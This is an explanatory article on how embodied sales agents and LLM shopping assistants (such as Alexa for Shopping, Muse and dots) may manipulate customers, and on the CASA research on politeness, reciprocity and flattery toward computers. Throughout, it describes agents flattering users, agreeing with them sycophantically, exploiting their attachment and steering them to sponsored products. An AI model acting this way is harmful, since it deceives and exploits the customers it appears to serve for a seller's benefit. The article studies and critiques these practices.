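# How Embodied Agents and Shopping Assistants Can Manipulate Their Users

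## What are embodied sales agents, and why do they raise a worry about manipulation?

An embodied sales agent is a computer program that helps a company sell by talking with customers through a visible body or face, such as a drawing on a web page, an animated presenter in a video or a robot on a shop floor. It belongs to a wider class that researchers call embodied conversational agents, which are also used for teaching, health advice and games. A sales agent greets people, chats, answers questions and recommends products, and it often keeps a record of what each customer has said and bought. Human salespeople do much the same, but customers are used to dealing with them. With software, one company decides how the agent talks with every customer, and customers may still respond to it as they would to a helpful person. Critics fear that sellers will use this response against them.

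Social cues are features that people normally associate with another person, such as a face, a voice, a name, praise or small talk. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to a machine, and social presence is the user's sense of being with another social being. Persuasion is a broad, neutral term for any attempt, without force, to change what someone believes or does. An agent that correctly points out that the cheaper washing machine uses less water persuades by informing. If the agent says only two machines are left when the warehouse is full, the company behind it is practising deception, which means causing or sustaining a false belief on purpose. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but a working definition is influence that bypasses someone's judgement or exploits a weakness in it, instead of informing it. An agent that shows a hurt expression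 when the customer turns to leave might count as manipulation, because the expression gives the customer no information about the washing machines.

### The kinds of agent

The oldest commercial form of embodied agent is the on-screen sales character. In *Put Your Best Face Forward* (2000), Heckman and Wobbrock counted at least four companies producing such characters for corporate websites. Customers typed questions to the characters made by one of these companies, Extempo, and a synthetic voice answered.

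A shopping assistant recommends products and answers questions about them in conversation, with or without a body. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping is the largest example described here. Current assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. LLMs compose a new reply each time, whereas the older characters mostly relied on scripts.

Companion apps are chatbots that companies sell as friends, partners or confidants. In Replika, one of the best known, the user names a character, chooses its looks and talks with it day after day. These companies are mostly selling the relationship, so their interests differ from a shop's.

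Some embodied sales agents are robots in physical stores. *Should Social Robots in Retail Manipulate Customers?* (Bendel and Dos Santos Alves, 2022) describes several units of Pepper, a humanoid robot with a childlike voice, that have welcomed customers at the Glatt shopping mall in Zurich since 2017. When Pepper can't answer a question, a human employee appears on its chest display. Customers enjoy giving the robot a fist bump. Some retail robots also recognise faces, voices or emotions, which a shop could use to greet returning customers by name or to match offers to a person's apparent age, gender and mood.

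In live-stream selling, a presenter demonstrates goods on video while viewers comment and buy. Some of these presenters are now animated. In June 2025, the Chinese entrepreneur Luo Yonghao and a co-host used digital doubles of themselves to sell goods on a platform run by the search company Baidu. Luo is a real celebrity, so viewers may have been familiar with his face for years.

### A warning from 2000

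Heckman worked at Stanford's law school and Wobbrock in its computer science department. They wrote when web shops were still clumsy and many consumers avoided them. Designers hoped that friendly characters would bring back the conversation and company of a real store. Heckman and Wobbrock acknowledged the benefits but feared that the characters would work too well, because customers would mistake a limited program for a competent and trustworthy counterpart.

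They traced this "illusion of life" to five qualities: animation, gesture, natural language, emotion and personality. People readily take movement as a sign of life, even when it isn't realistic. A moving lamp can seem alive, and a cartoon animal may be more convincing than a drawn human, because viewers hold the human to a higher standard. Gestures are movements that carry information, and people hardly notice them when they fit the speech. Natural language makes a program look intelligent whether or not it understands anything. A program only has to show a fitting emotional response for people to treat it as a being that has emotions. Personality is the overall impression that the other four qualities leave when they are consistent. A customer who often meets the same personality may grow fond of it and trust it more.

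Heckman and Wobbrock argue that the illusion becomes risky because of three human tendencies. First, people personify objects, as when they name their cars or suspect their computers of sabotage. Here Heckman and Wobbrock drew on research by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who claimed that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know computers are not people. This claim later became known as "computers are social actors" (CASA). Second, people trust specialists, and a program can easily present itself as one. A saleswoman character dressed as a racing driver should sell cars better than a cartoon animal with no claim to expertise. Third, people form relationships, even with things that cannot return them. Owners of the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet of the 1990s, mourned its death and wrote eulogies in online graveyards.

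The paper gives an invented case in which a character called Astrology Ally remembers a user's name, birthday, likes and important life events, and the user becomes attached to it. The website then charges for Ally's investment advice, and the user invests heavily and loses the money. None of these steps requires a lie about a product, but the user's attachment leads them to give the advice more weight than they should.

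The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Parts of it rely on analogy, and grieving over a virtual pet is quite different from overpaying for a camera. Heckman and Wobbrock also raised the obvious objection that a visibly limited cartoon should not fool people so easily. They answered by citing research by Reeves and Nass, so the strength of their warning depends on those findings and on whether politeness toward computers in a laboratory extends to spending money.

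One of their concerns was that a sales character unable to understand a technical question would hide this by turning the question around or changing the subject, as the early chatbot Eliza did. LLM assistants can usually give a substantive answer, which removes some of the danger of misplaced trust. But because trusting the assistant is now more reasonable in general, that trust is also more valuable to whoever controls the recommendations.

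### From web characters to agents that buy

The characters of the late 1990s did not take over online shopping, though some lasted. IKEA had a drawn assistant called Anna on its website for years. Amazon's Alexa, which has a voice but no face, launched on a home speaker in 2014. Around 2016, malls in San Francisco and elsewhere began to try out Pepper, but the larger change came later with LLMs.

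Amazon introduced the shopping assistant Rufus in February 2024, according to the trade magazine Chain Store Age. Rufus routes each question to one of several language models, including one Amazon built on its own store knowledge, and draws on product data, customer reviews and articles to write its reply. Amazon later added a memory of each customer's shopping. If a parent has mentioned two young sons who love sports, Rufus suggests sports games and books about athletes when the parent asks for gift ideas.

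In May 2026 Amazon merged Rufus with its household assistant Alexa+ under the name Alexa for Shopping. Customers had to click an icon to start Rufus, but the new assistant answers in the main search bar by default, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported. It compares products, shows a year of price history, fills the cart on a schedule, buys an item when it falls to a price the customer has set, and can place orders with other retailers. It also shares information between the shop and the home. In an example from Amazon, a customer types in a dishwasher's error code and the assistant already knows the brand, because the customer once asked about detergent through a smart display. The assistant launched in the United States, and Amazon has since opened a test version to selected customers in the United Arab Emirates. On 6 November 2026 Amazon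 began inviting some US customers to shop by text message. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, notes that the assistant appears in the phone's contact list alongside friends and family.

General chatbots now help people shop too. Walmart has used its own assistant, Sparky, to power a shopping app within ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *A leaked Amazon pitch deck makes the case for Rufus ads*. ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes purchases inside the chat once the user approves them. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that OpenAI extended Wallet to US Plus subscribers on 2 December 2026.

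On the same day, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called dots, to Plus subscribers worldwide. A personal agent works through the user's own accounts and can act without being asked each time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees. An agent that does this reliably serves the buyer's interests over the seller's, and any fair account of the risks has to acknowledge that benefit.

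Meta's Muse, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user, according to Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It reached Britain in November. Meta promises that every purchase in Britain needs a separate approval, even when the user has connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Sataua's *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026), written at the launch, reported that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

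The newest products have also brought back some of the old social cues. Meta (2026) advertises that talking to Muse works "just like messaging another person". Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes how users can name their agent, create an avatar and set how it communicates. OpenAI draws its dots as fuzzy, coloured creatures, and one journalist's was a pillowy blue cloud named Kicker.

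### Whose agent is it?

Amazon presents its assistant to customers as a servant. In the launch statement, one of its vice presidents likens it to "having an expert personal shopper who already knows you". But the company describes the same conversations to advertisers as a place to sell. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) calls it "a fundamentally engaging advertising moment" when a customer asks Alexa for the best lamp for a child's room, because the customer has just stated a wish, its context and a preference in plain words.

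A customer tells the shopping assistant what they need, and it picks a few products from a very large catalogue. Some of the places go to sponsored products, which the seller or platform has a commercial reason to promote. Amazon Ads describes the result on Alexa+ as a mix of "organic and sponsored options". A language model can then write text to accompany the advertisement. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI personal shopper is sharing ads with its advice* reported that when advertisements first came to Rufus, Amazon told advertisers the assistant might generate text to suit the conversation. Finally, the customer can buy on the spot. In June 2026 Amazon introduced advertisements that let a customer go from seeing the advertisement to paying within one conversation with Alexa+. In the example from Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), a person looking for dinner ideas sees an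 advertisement for a pizza chain, and Alexa suggests their favourite topping, drawing on past conversations.

Each step has a precedent in ordinary retail. Supermarkets sell shelf space, and search pages carry advertisements. But a spoken or texted reply has room for only a few products, so a shopper sees fewer rival brands than on a shelf. Rijo points out that the items Amazon's system mentions in such a reply will get almost all the attention, and that Amazon has not said how advertising will work in the text channel.

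The agent has an ordinary conflict of interest because it appears to serve the user while a seller or platform pays for it and configures it. A shop assistant on commission has one too. Several of the 328 people who completed an online survey reported by Bendel and Dos Santos Alves saw sales robots this way and thought it naive to expect a shop to use them only in the customer's interest. Others minded, and more people said they would feel deceived or betrayed if the customer found out about the manipulation indirectly (143) than if the robot disclosed it (93). These are guesses about an imagined encounter, and only ten of the respondents had ever received advice from a Pepper robot.

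The conflict depends on how the company makes money. Dots come with a paid subscription, whereas Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. A company that takes a cut of each sale benefits when the user buys something rather than nothing, and if the cut is a percentage, it earns more from more expensive items. Asking users to approve purchases at checkout protects them from purchases they never agreed to, but does little about the agent's earlier choice of which products to show them.

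Companies have a motive to steer customers, but it is unclear whether the steering works. Amazon Ads claims that adding conversational prompts to one type of advertisement raises conversions, the share of viewers who go on to buy, by 6%, but does not explain how it measured this. EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon’s AI* calls the results of such advertisements poor. Amazon also reported that customers who use Rufus are over 60% more likely to buy during that shopping trip. But people who are about to buy have more reason to ask questions about a product, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference Rufus caused.

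Besides purchases, the most visible target, a seller may want to influence two other things. One is the disclosure of personal data. Heckman and Wobbrock imagined an agent that casually asks for a customer's birthday and later sends a $20 gift certificate. The gift encourages another visit and may also trigger reciprocity, the rule that people should help those who have helped them. Heckman and Wobbrock also expected adaptive agents to pass their profiles of users to advertisers. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta promises to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising, which suggests that the company expects users to worry about this use of their data.

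The remaining target is the user's time, since a subscription companion app earns more for each month the user stays, and a shop gains from a longer conversation about one brand. Pressure can backfire, because people who sense a threat to their freedom to choose often resist, which psychologists call reactance. Designers use the term "dark patterns" for screens that steer users into choices that serve the company at the users' expense. A talking agent could do the same through conversation, using a plea or a well-timed question instead of a hidden button.

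Much of the recent evidence on these risks comes from agents that have no body. Researchers often test LLMs as typed chat, partly because it is cheap and partly because many commercial assistants take that form. Heckman and Wobbrock would have thought such programs could be harmful too, because they counted a program without a body as anthropomorphic if it used natural language, and judged language to be arguably the strongest of the five qualities. But an experiment with typed chat can measure only the effects of the conversation. To learn what a face or a body adds, researchers have to keep the words the same and vary the body.

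## Do people treat computers as social beings?

Heckman and Wobbrock's warning about sales characters rested on experiments that Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford began in the early 1990s. People in those experiments seemed to be polite to computers, repay their help and enjoy their flattery, even when the computer showed only plain text. If that is right, a company could draw on a customer's social habits with a few lines of friendly writing. But several researchers who later repeated the experiments got different results, and the most exact repetition, published in 2023, found no sign of the politeness effect.

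### Putting a computer in a person's place

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, set out the method behind the "computers are social actors" (CASA) research. A researcher takes a known finding about how people treat one another, replaces one of the people with a computer, and keeps the rest of the procedure and the measurements the same. If people still behave as the finding predicts, they have applied a social rule to a machine. The claim is about people who know that a computer is not a person, so the researchers recruited experienced computer users to rule out confusion as an explanation.

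Nass and colleagues based their teammate experiment on the finding that people adopt the views of teammates more readily than those of outsiders. They asked 56 students to rank 12 objects, such as a flashlight and a bottle of salt tablets, by their value for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged typed comments with a computer about every object and ranked the list again. The program derived its own ranking from the student's by a fixed rule, so it disagreed equally with everyone. The experimenters told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and told the rest that they were working as individuals. Regardless of team, half of the students expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half expected to be evaluated only on their own work.

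Students who expected to share an evaluation with the computer moved their final rankings closer to its rankings. They also rated its comments as friendlier and more helpful, though everyone had read the same comments. The team name had no effect. Nass and colleagues thought a name might have no effect among people either unless something depended on it, but they did not test this with human teammates. The result suggests that a shop would achieve less by calling its assistant "your partner" than by convincing customers that the assistant does well only when they do.

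### Politeness

People who judge someone's work are usually kinder when that person asks for their opinion than when someone else does. Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber based the best-known CASA experiment, published in 1994, on this tendency. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure. A student sat at a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date. The experimenter said the program would choose facts to suit the student's knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20. The student then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions, and the program told every student that they had answered the same eight correctly. It also praised its own teaching with comments such as "this computer performed extremely well", which made it clear that a polite evaluation would be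 a favorable one.

Finally, the students rated the tutoring and the scoring on 21 scales, with adjectives such as "competent", "fair" and "warm". One group gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them, and another on an identical computer in a different room. On a combined index, students who stayed at the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, while those who moved gave 4.5. Ratings at the same computer also varied less from person to person. The researchers took this smaller variation as a sign of white lies, since honest opinions should differ more.

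Nass's team had removed almost everything that might suggest a person. The program showed no pictures, called itself "this computer" and never "I", and expressed no feelings. A version with a spoken voice produced the same pattern. But each group had only ten members, and the groups differed by roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for so subtle an effect. The effects reported in small published experiments tend to be too large, because only large differences stand out from the noise. Students also gave up nothing by rating the computer kindly. A shopping assistant that asks customers to rate its own service might well collect inflated scores, but it doesn't follow that those customers would pay more.

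### Reciprocity

Returning a favour takes some effort, so it is a more demanding test than giving a kind rating. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) randomly assigned 76 people to four groups. Participants first used a computer that appeared to search the web for information they needed and returned either very useful or mediocre results. A computer then asked them to help build a colour palette to match human vision, by comparing as many colours as they liked. Half the participants did this on the machine that had run the search, and half on an identical machine.

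Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed with the same machine completed 11.0 colour comparisons on average, compared with 5.9 for those who switched to another. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task, 104 seconds rather than 60, and got more of the comparisons right. The pattern reversed after mediocre results, when people who stayed with the same machine made more mistakes than people who switched. Fogg and Nass called this retaliation.

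Causes other than a sense of obligation could also explain this. People who have just succeeded at one desk may feel like continuing there, and people who have been frustrated may stop concentrating. Those who got good results and stayed at the same desk reported feeling happier, which fits either explanation. The stakes were also low, since the extra help took about 44 seconds.

Fogg and Nass thought users might be more likely to comply with an agent that had already helped them. They suggested that a designer could present the system's routine work as a favour, and could avoid retaliation after a poor performance by using a different agent for the next task. Both techniques would suit a seller who wanted goodwill without providing better service. Fogg and Nass left open when such persuasion would be ethical.

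*I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) repeated part of the experiment at the University of Utah. The helpful computer appeared to search 647 database entries for about 22 seconds, then displayed relevant advice on desert survival. The unhelpful one stopped after 89 entries and about two seconds, then displayed useless facts, such as the history of flashlights. Afterwards the program asked each student to rank colours by brightness for as long as they wished. Students did no more ranking for the helpful computer than for the unhelpful one.

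This failure counts against the reciprocity result, but not decisively. Gerritsen and colleagues compared a helpful machine with an unhelpful one but left out the comparison between the same machine and a different one. They also told every student at the outset that taking part would improve new software, so everyone had a reason to help. They excluded seven of the 61 students for performing a very large number of favours, and those students may have been the keenest to reciprocate. Even without them, the number of favours varied widely (mean 10.9, standard deviation 11.5). Fogg and Nass did not report the spread within their own groups. If it was as wide, a gap of five comparisons between groups of 19 would not be unusual by chance.

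### Flattery

Nass's group also tested whether people enjoy praise they know is empty. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback. One group received praise they believed was sincere, another received flattery they knew had nothing to do with their performance, and the third received neutral, generic feedback. Compared with those who got generic feedback, people who were flattered were in a better mood, believed they had performed better, and thought more highly of both the interaction and the computer. Sincere praise had much the same effects.

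These effects all concern what people felt or said. Researchers in Japan later studied behaviour in two experiments, with 72 and 60 participants. In a quiz game, the computer sometimes suggested that the player's answer might be wrong, and the researchers counted how often players changed their answers. In a guessing game, the computer tried to work out which animal the player was thinking of. Both games ended with a request to add entries to the computer's database. During the games, the computer displayed flattering, critical or neutral messages. Flattery left people calmer and more relaxed, and criticism made the computer less likeable, but neither changed how often people accepted its suggestions or how much they contributed to the database. A seller who relied on compliments might therefore please customers without changing what they buy.

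LLMs can flatter more subtly by adopting the user's opinions. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) varied agreement and praise separately in an experiment in which 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot either praised the user's points or kept a neutral tone. With each tone, some versions sided with the user after hearing their opinion, while others kept presenting arguments for and against.

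Praise raised users' sense of social presence from 3.56 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale, and users who felt more presence also tended to trust the chatbot more. Compared with a neutral tone, praise lowered the chatbot's authenticity rating from 4.09 to 3.55 when it agreed with users, but raised it from 3.71 to 4.03 when it kept giving both sides. An assistant that calmly tells customers their favourite camera is the right choice may therefore win more undeserved trust than one that also praises their taste.

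The conversations lasted less than six minutes on average, and users' opinions of self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. Users also noticed little difference in tone, rating the praising versions 4.97 for friendliness and encouragement and the neutral ones 4.81. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants instead discussed an issue from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model made them less inclined to act for other people's benefit and more dependent on the AI.

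Outside the laboratory, praise from a bot may have little effect. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to users of the discussion site Reddit between April 2025 and January 2026. They tracked 2,442 users, including a control group that received nothing. Each award cost a dollar and came with a short private message, either from an account that looked human or from one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that their post had won a lottery.

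Recipients wrote back to the human account more often than to the bot. None of the awards led people to write more over the next 12 hours, and people who won the bot's lottery wrote less than the control group. That drop could be due to chance, because Oda and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made. Many recipients may also not have noticed the award. The bot asked for nothing in return, so the experiment did not test whether people would repay a bot that did ask.

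### Mindless habit, belief or courtesy to the programmer?

Reeves and Nass explained the CASA findings through evolution. For most of human history, only living things, chiefly other people, could talk or give praise. The brain developed fast reactions to such signals and has had no time to develop different ones for machines. On this account, a social cue sets off the reaction before the user considers where the cue comes from. Psychologists call such a response mindless, meaning it involves no deliberation. Reeves and Nass contrasted it with anthropomorphism, by which they meant a conscious belief that the machine has human traits. They thought such a belief took too much effort to occur often, especially in tired or distracted people.

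One argument for the mindless account is that participants behaved socially toward computers even while denying that computers deserved it, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts. The denial is weak evidence, though, because a student who has just been kind to a computer may be embarrassed to admit it, and people are often poor judges of why they did something.

A simpler explanation is that users are being polite to the people behind the machine, such as the programmer or the experimenter. In the comparison between two identical computers, the same experimenter ran the session in both rooms, so courtesy to the experimenter should have raised both sets of ratings and could not have produced the gap between 5.6 and 4.5. Courtesy to the programmer is harder to rule out, because a student might have supposed that the tutor's author would see answers typed into the tutor's own machine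 but not those typed next door. The comparison also works only if people regard two identical machines as separate parties, which they do not always do. In an experiment in Japan, people who had received help from one computer helped a second computer in return if it was the same brand, but not if it was a different brand. This suggests that gratitude for an assistant's help could pass to the company, which might benefit a retailer.

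Some people give openly anthropomorphic reasons for how they treat more expressive agents. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) reports that people felt more empathy for a chatbot that had a human identity or expressed emotions, and that this empathy made them more willing to help it. Asked why they had helped, some participants said they felt for the chatbot in its situation, and some said it seemed human. A student who insists that a computer is only a machine would not give these reasons. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) treats mindless and deliberate anthropomorphism as complementary processes.

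How to protect customers depends on why they respond socially to an assistant. If the response is mindless, a notice that the assistant is a machine should do little, since Nass's participants already knew they were using one. If the response depends on what customers believe they are talking to, the notice should weaken it. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, tested the effect of such a label on 40 students in a mock job interview. All of them heard the same recorded questions, in a voice distorted enough to pass for a person or a program. The experimenters told half of the students that the interviewer was a person and the other half that it was a computer. The two groups rated the interviewer alike, but a hidden camera showed that students smiled during 13% of the questions from the supposed human and 8% of those from the supposed computer. They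 filled silences during 47% and 28%.

Aharoni and Fridlund also pointed out that many CASA studies had no human comparison group. Without one, an experiment can show that a social rule has some effect with computers, but not that the effect is as strong as it would be between people. A more recent comparison using LLM-written messages is consistent with the smile results. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labelled as human. The wording alone did not produce the advantage, so people's beliefs about their partner must have played a part.

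### The failed replication

Heyselaar, a communication researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants. The study used the scripts and materials that Nass and his colleagues had published, including the facts about American teenagers and the computer's praise for itself. After the tutoring, 74 people rated the computer on the same machine and 58 on an identical one next door. The average rating was 5.7 in both groups. The spread of the answers was also nearly equal, so the study did not reproduce the difference in spread that had been taken as a sign of white lies.

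With groups of this size, the margin of error is roughly a third of a standard deviation, so the result rules out an effect close to the size of the one from 1994, but not a small one. It also contradicts the strongest version of the theory. Reeves and Nass wrote that "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media", and argued that age, knowledge and experience made no difference. If the reaction came from an ancient and fixed part of human psychology, it should not have disappeared within 30 years.

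Heyselaar raises another possible explanation as a caveat. People now assume that computers share data through the internet, so participants who moved next door may have thought the tutor could still see their answers and been polite there too. Both groups in 2022 did give ratings about as high as the polite group's in 1994, which fits this explanation. But the match is weak evidence, because the Dutch students may simply have liked the session more than the Stanford students had. The original experiment also had a third group who answered on paper. A similar group might have helped to settle the question, but Heyselaar left it out because switching from screen to paper could itself change people's answers.

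The replication covered only one social rule, and Heyselaar could not obtain the original model of computer. Reciprocity and flattery need their own direct replications with larger samples. The earlier failures in Utah and Japan give some reason to expect weaker effects for these two rules as well, but neither group followed the original procedure closely enough to settle the question.

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. Nass's participants used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that gave praise would have surprised them. Heyselaar thinks earlier studies that repeated the experiments with other devices fit this pattern. Researchers found social responses to a talking car navigation system in 2005, to a lost robot asking for directions in 2016 and later to Alexa, but not to a text chatbot in 2003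 or to robots in 2021. Novelty can also wear off within weeks. People who talked repeatedly with one chatbot over three weeks rated its likeability and their intimacy with it lower after each conversation.

The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It is unclear why a chatbot in 2003 should count as familiar and Alexa, which had been on sale for years before the experiment, as new. Anyone who sorts studies into new and old technology after seeing their results can make the pattern fit. A fair test would measure each participant's familiarity with the device and predict the size of the effect in advance. Heyselaar also expects chatbots and robots to lose their social effect within a generation. But companies keep giving their assistants new abilities, while the 1994 program stayed the same as its users changed, so the novelty may not wear off in the same way.

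### Revised theories and newer tests

Two years before the failed replication, Lombard and Xu complained that CASA described results without stating testable propositions. Their replacement, "media are social actors", consists of nine such propositions and distinguishes between stronger and weaker cues. A primary cue, such as a face or a human-sounding voice, is enough on its own to produce a social response, but a secondary cue, such as movement or a machine-like voice, is not. Lombard and Xu class language as a secondary cue because its effect depends so heavily on wording. They point out that a water bottle labeled "drink me" may provoke more of a social reaction than one labeled "drink it".

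Heckman and Wobbrock had judged language to be arguably the strongest cue. Lombard and Xu's ranking may underrate current assistants, since they wrote before LLM chatbots became common. It is also unclear what their theory predicts for the politeness experiment. The tutor used only plain text, which should not have been enough to produce a social response. But Lombard and Xu also hold that interactivity, which they see as a product of several cues together, can produce a social response by itself, and the tutor appeared to respond to each student. The theory is therefore compatible with both the 1994 and 2022 results, so neither is strong evidence for it.

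*The User-In-Context Framework* points out that the 1990s experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. A shopping assistant that remembers a customer's children and last three purchases can adapt to that person over months, and the customer may come to confide in it. The experiments cannot show whether that history strengthens the social response or whether the customer gets used to the assistant and stops noticing its politeness.

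*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) partly repeated a 2019 experiment on commercial chatbots that wrote to customers in a personal, conversational style. The style still increased social presence, which in turn improved people's attitude to the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in 2019, as the novelty account would predict. But repetitions of published experiments often produce smaller effects anyway, so customers may not have changed.

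The broadest comparison is *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. In each study, people dealt with, or imagined dealing with, either a computer agent or a human partner who performed equally well. People were 0.65 standard deviations less willing to act for an agent's benefit than for a human's, and 0.38 less concerned to treat it morally. On this scale, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. People also found agents less likeable and less competent, and held them less responsible for what happened.

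Other responses hardly differed. The gap was 0.02 for trust measured by behaviour, 0.03 for disclosing personal information, and almost zero for social alignment, which includes taking a partner's advice. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value agents as useful partners about as much as they value humans, but care less about them for their own sake. This only partly supports CASA, which would predict similar kindness as well as similar trust. The combination may suit sellers, because customers who would not do an assistant a favour may still follow its recommendations and tell it what they earn.

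However, people may trust agents and humans equally for reasons that are not social. People also rely on calculators and good maps, and an agent that performs as well as a human deserves about the same reliance, so comparing trust in agents and humans cannot show that social cues caused it. None of the pooled studies used generative AI, and most covered a single encounter, so they also provide little evidence about an assistant that someone consults every week.

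In shops and customer service, people still seem to prefer humans. In the service encounters that Zhou and colleagues examined, agents were less likeable than human partners by 0.59 standard deviations. Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, note that customers tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones. Copying a good salesperson's manners doesn't always help. In the experiments in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), small talk from an AI representative, such as a remark about the flu season, backfired with customers.

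## What does a face, a voice or a body add?

A company can make a sales agent seem more like a person by giving it a chatty writing style, a voice, a face or body on a screen, or a physical robot body. Products and experiments often combine several of these. A talking avatar, for example, differs from a text chatbot in having both a face and a voice, and people usually speak to it rather than type. If the avatar is more persuasive, the cause may be its voice or the fact that people speak to it, rather than its face.

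Researchers also measure different outcomes. Many ask whether people trust the agent or would follow its advice, some ask what people would pay, and only a few watch what people do with real money. Stated intentions are a poor substitute for behaviour, because people act on their intentions only about half the time.

### Writing like a person

In one experiment, 237 Americans chose a scent for a custom perfume with help from a text chatbot that had no picture. One version went by the name Jessie, wrote "I", addressed customers by name and made small talk. The other introduced itself as the "Automated Fragrance Chatbot" and wrote like an online form. People who used Jessie rated the perfume as suiting them slightly better, at 5.71 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.40. They also said they would pay more, 259 on average compared with 210, but with standard deviations of around 600, that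 difference could easily be due to chance.

A human-like style may also help with some kinds of advice but not others. Laban and Araujo (2022), in *Don’t Take it Personally*, asked 266 Americans for their favourite cuisine, their budget and a location, and then recommended restaurants. Half the participants used Emma, a chatbot that greeted them and wrote in the first person, and half used an ordinary web page with buttons and icons. The system told some people that the recommendations were based on their answers and others that they were based on their online behaviour and social media, although it had collected no such data.

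When the advice supposedly came from people's own answers, they said they were more likely to follow Emma than the web page, by 0.82 points on a seven-point scale. This figure excludes any effect Emma had by changing how much control, trust or risk people felt. When the advice supposedly came from their online data, Emma's advantage was only 0.09 points, indistinguishable from zero. People also found both Emma and the web page less trustworthy and riskier in that case. Emma's friendliness did not overcome their unease about the use of their data. A shopping assistant that draws on a customer's past conversations could meet the same resistance if it reveals where its suggestions come from.

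The restaurants were fictional and nobody booked a table, so these are statements about a hypothetical dinner. Answering Emma's questions in a chat also feels different from filling in boxes on a web page, so Laban and Araujo cannot separate the effect of a friendly tone from the effect of having a conversation.

### A voice and a face on the screen

Animated sales characters with expressive faces and voices tend to make online shoppers feel more social presence and trust. However, experiments comparing these characters with plain text provide little evidence that they are also more persuasive.

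Schulman and Bickmore, in *Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent*, came close to changing only the embodiment. They had 47 people discuss exercise with a computer agent. Some read its words on a screen and tapped their replies. Others talked aloud with Elizabeth, an animated woman who spoke in a synthetic voice, gestured and moved her eyes. Both versions used the same script, apart from small changes to 2% of the agent's lines. Before and after the main conversation, participants ranked ten statements about exercise by personal importance.

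Both agents moved people's rankings in the intended direction by about 0.3 places on average, so Elizabeth, the animated character, did no better than the text version. But only 25 people used the text version and 22 used the animated one, and the margin of error was larger than the effect. The experiment rules out a very large advantage for the animated character, but either version could still be modestly more persuasive.

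It also shows that users' ratings can be a poor guide to how much an agent persuades them. Half the participants had first made small talk with their agent, which reduced the change in their rankings. Those who made small talk with Elizabeth rated her arguments higher than any other group did, at 6.56 out of 7, yet their rankings did not change. A company that chose between designs by customer ratings would have picked the version that persuaded people least.

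Schulman and Bickmore also describe two earlier experiments that isolated particular features. In one, listeners preferred a recorded human voice to a synthetic one but found the message no more persuasive. In the other, people heard the same kind of speech from a real person, a virtual person or a non-human virtual character. The speaker's visual realism made no significant difference, although people were more easily persuaded by speakers of the opposite sex.

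These experiments used scripted agents. LLM agents can hold a real conversation, which might make a voice or face more convincing because what the agent says now seems as human as how it looks or sounds. *Future You* (2025) compared text, voice and avatar versions of an agent that played the user's older self. Users' ratings of trust, engagement and persuasion did not differ significantly between the three. However, each group had only about 23 people, and the agent was meant to help users feel connected to their own future, not to sell them a product.

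Longer use may not reveal a difference either. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week randomised trial that compared a text chatbot with two voice versions. Using voice instead of text had no significant effect on users' loneliness or how much they socialised with other people. These outcomes matter for companion apps but are weak evidence about purchases.

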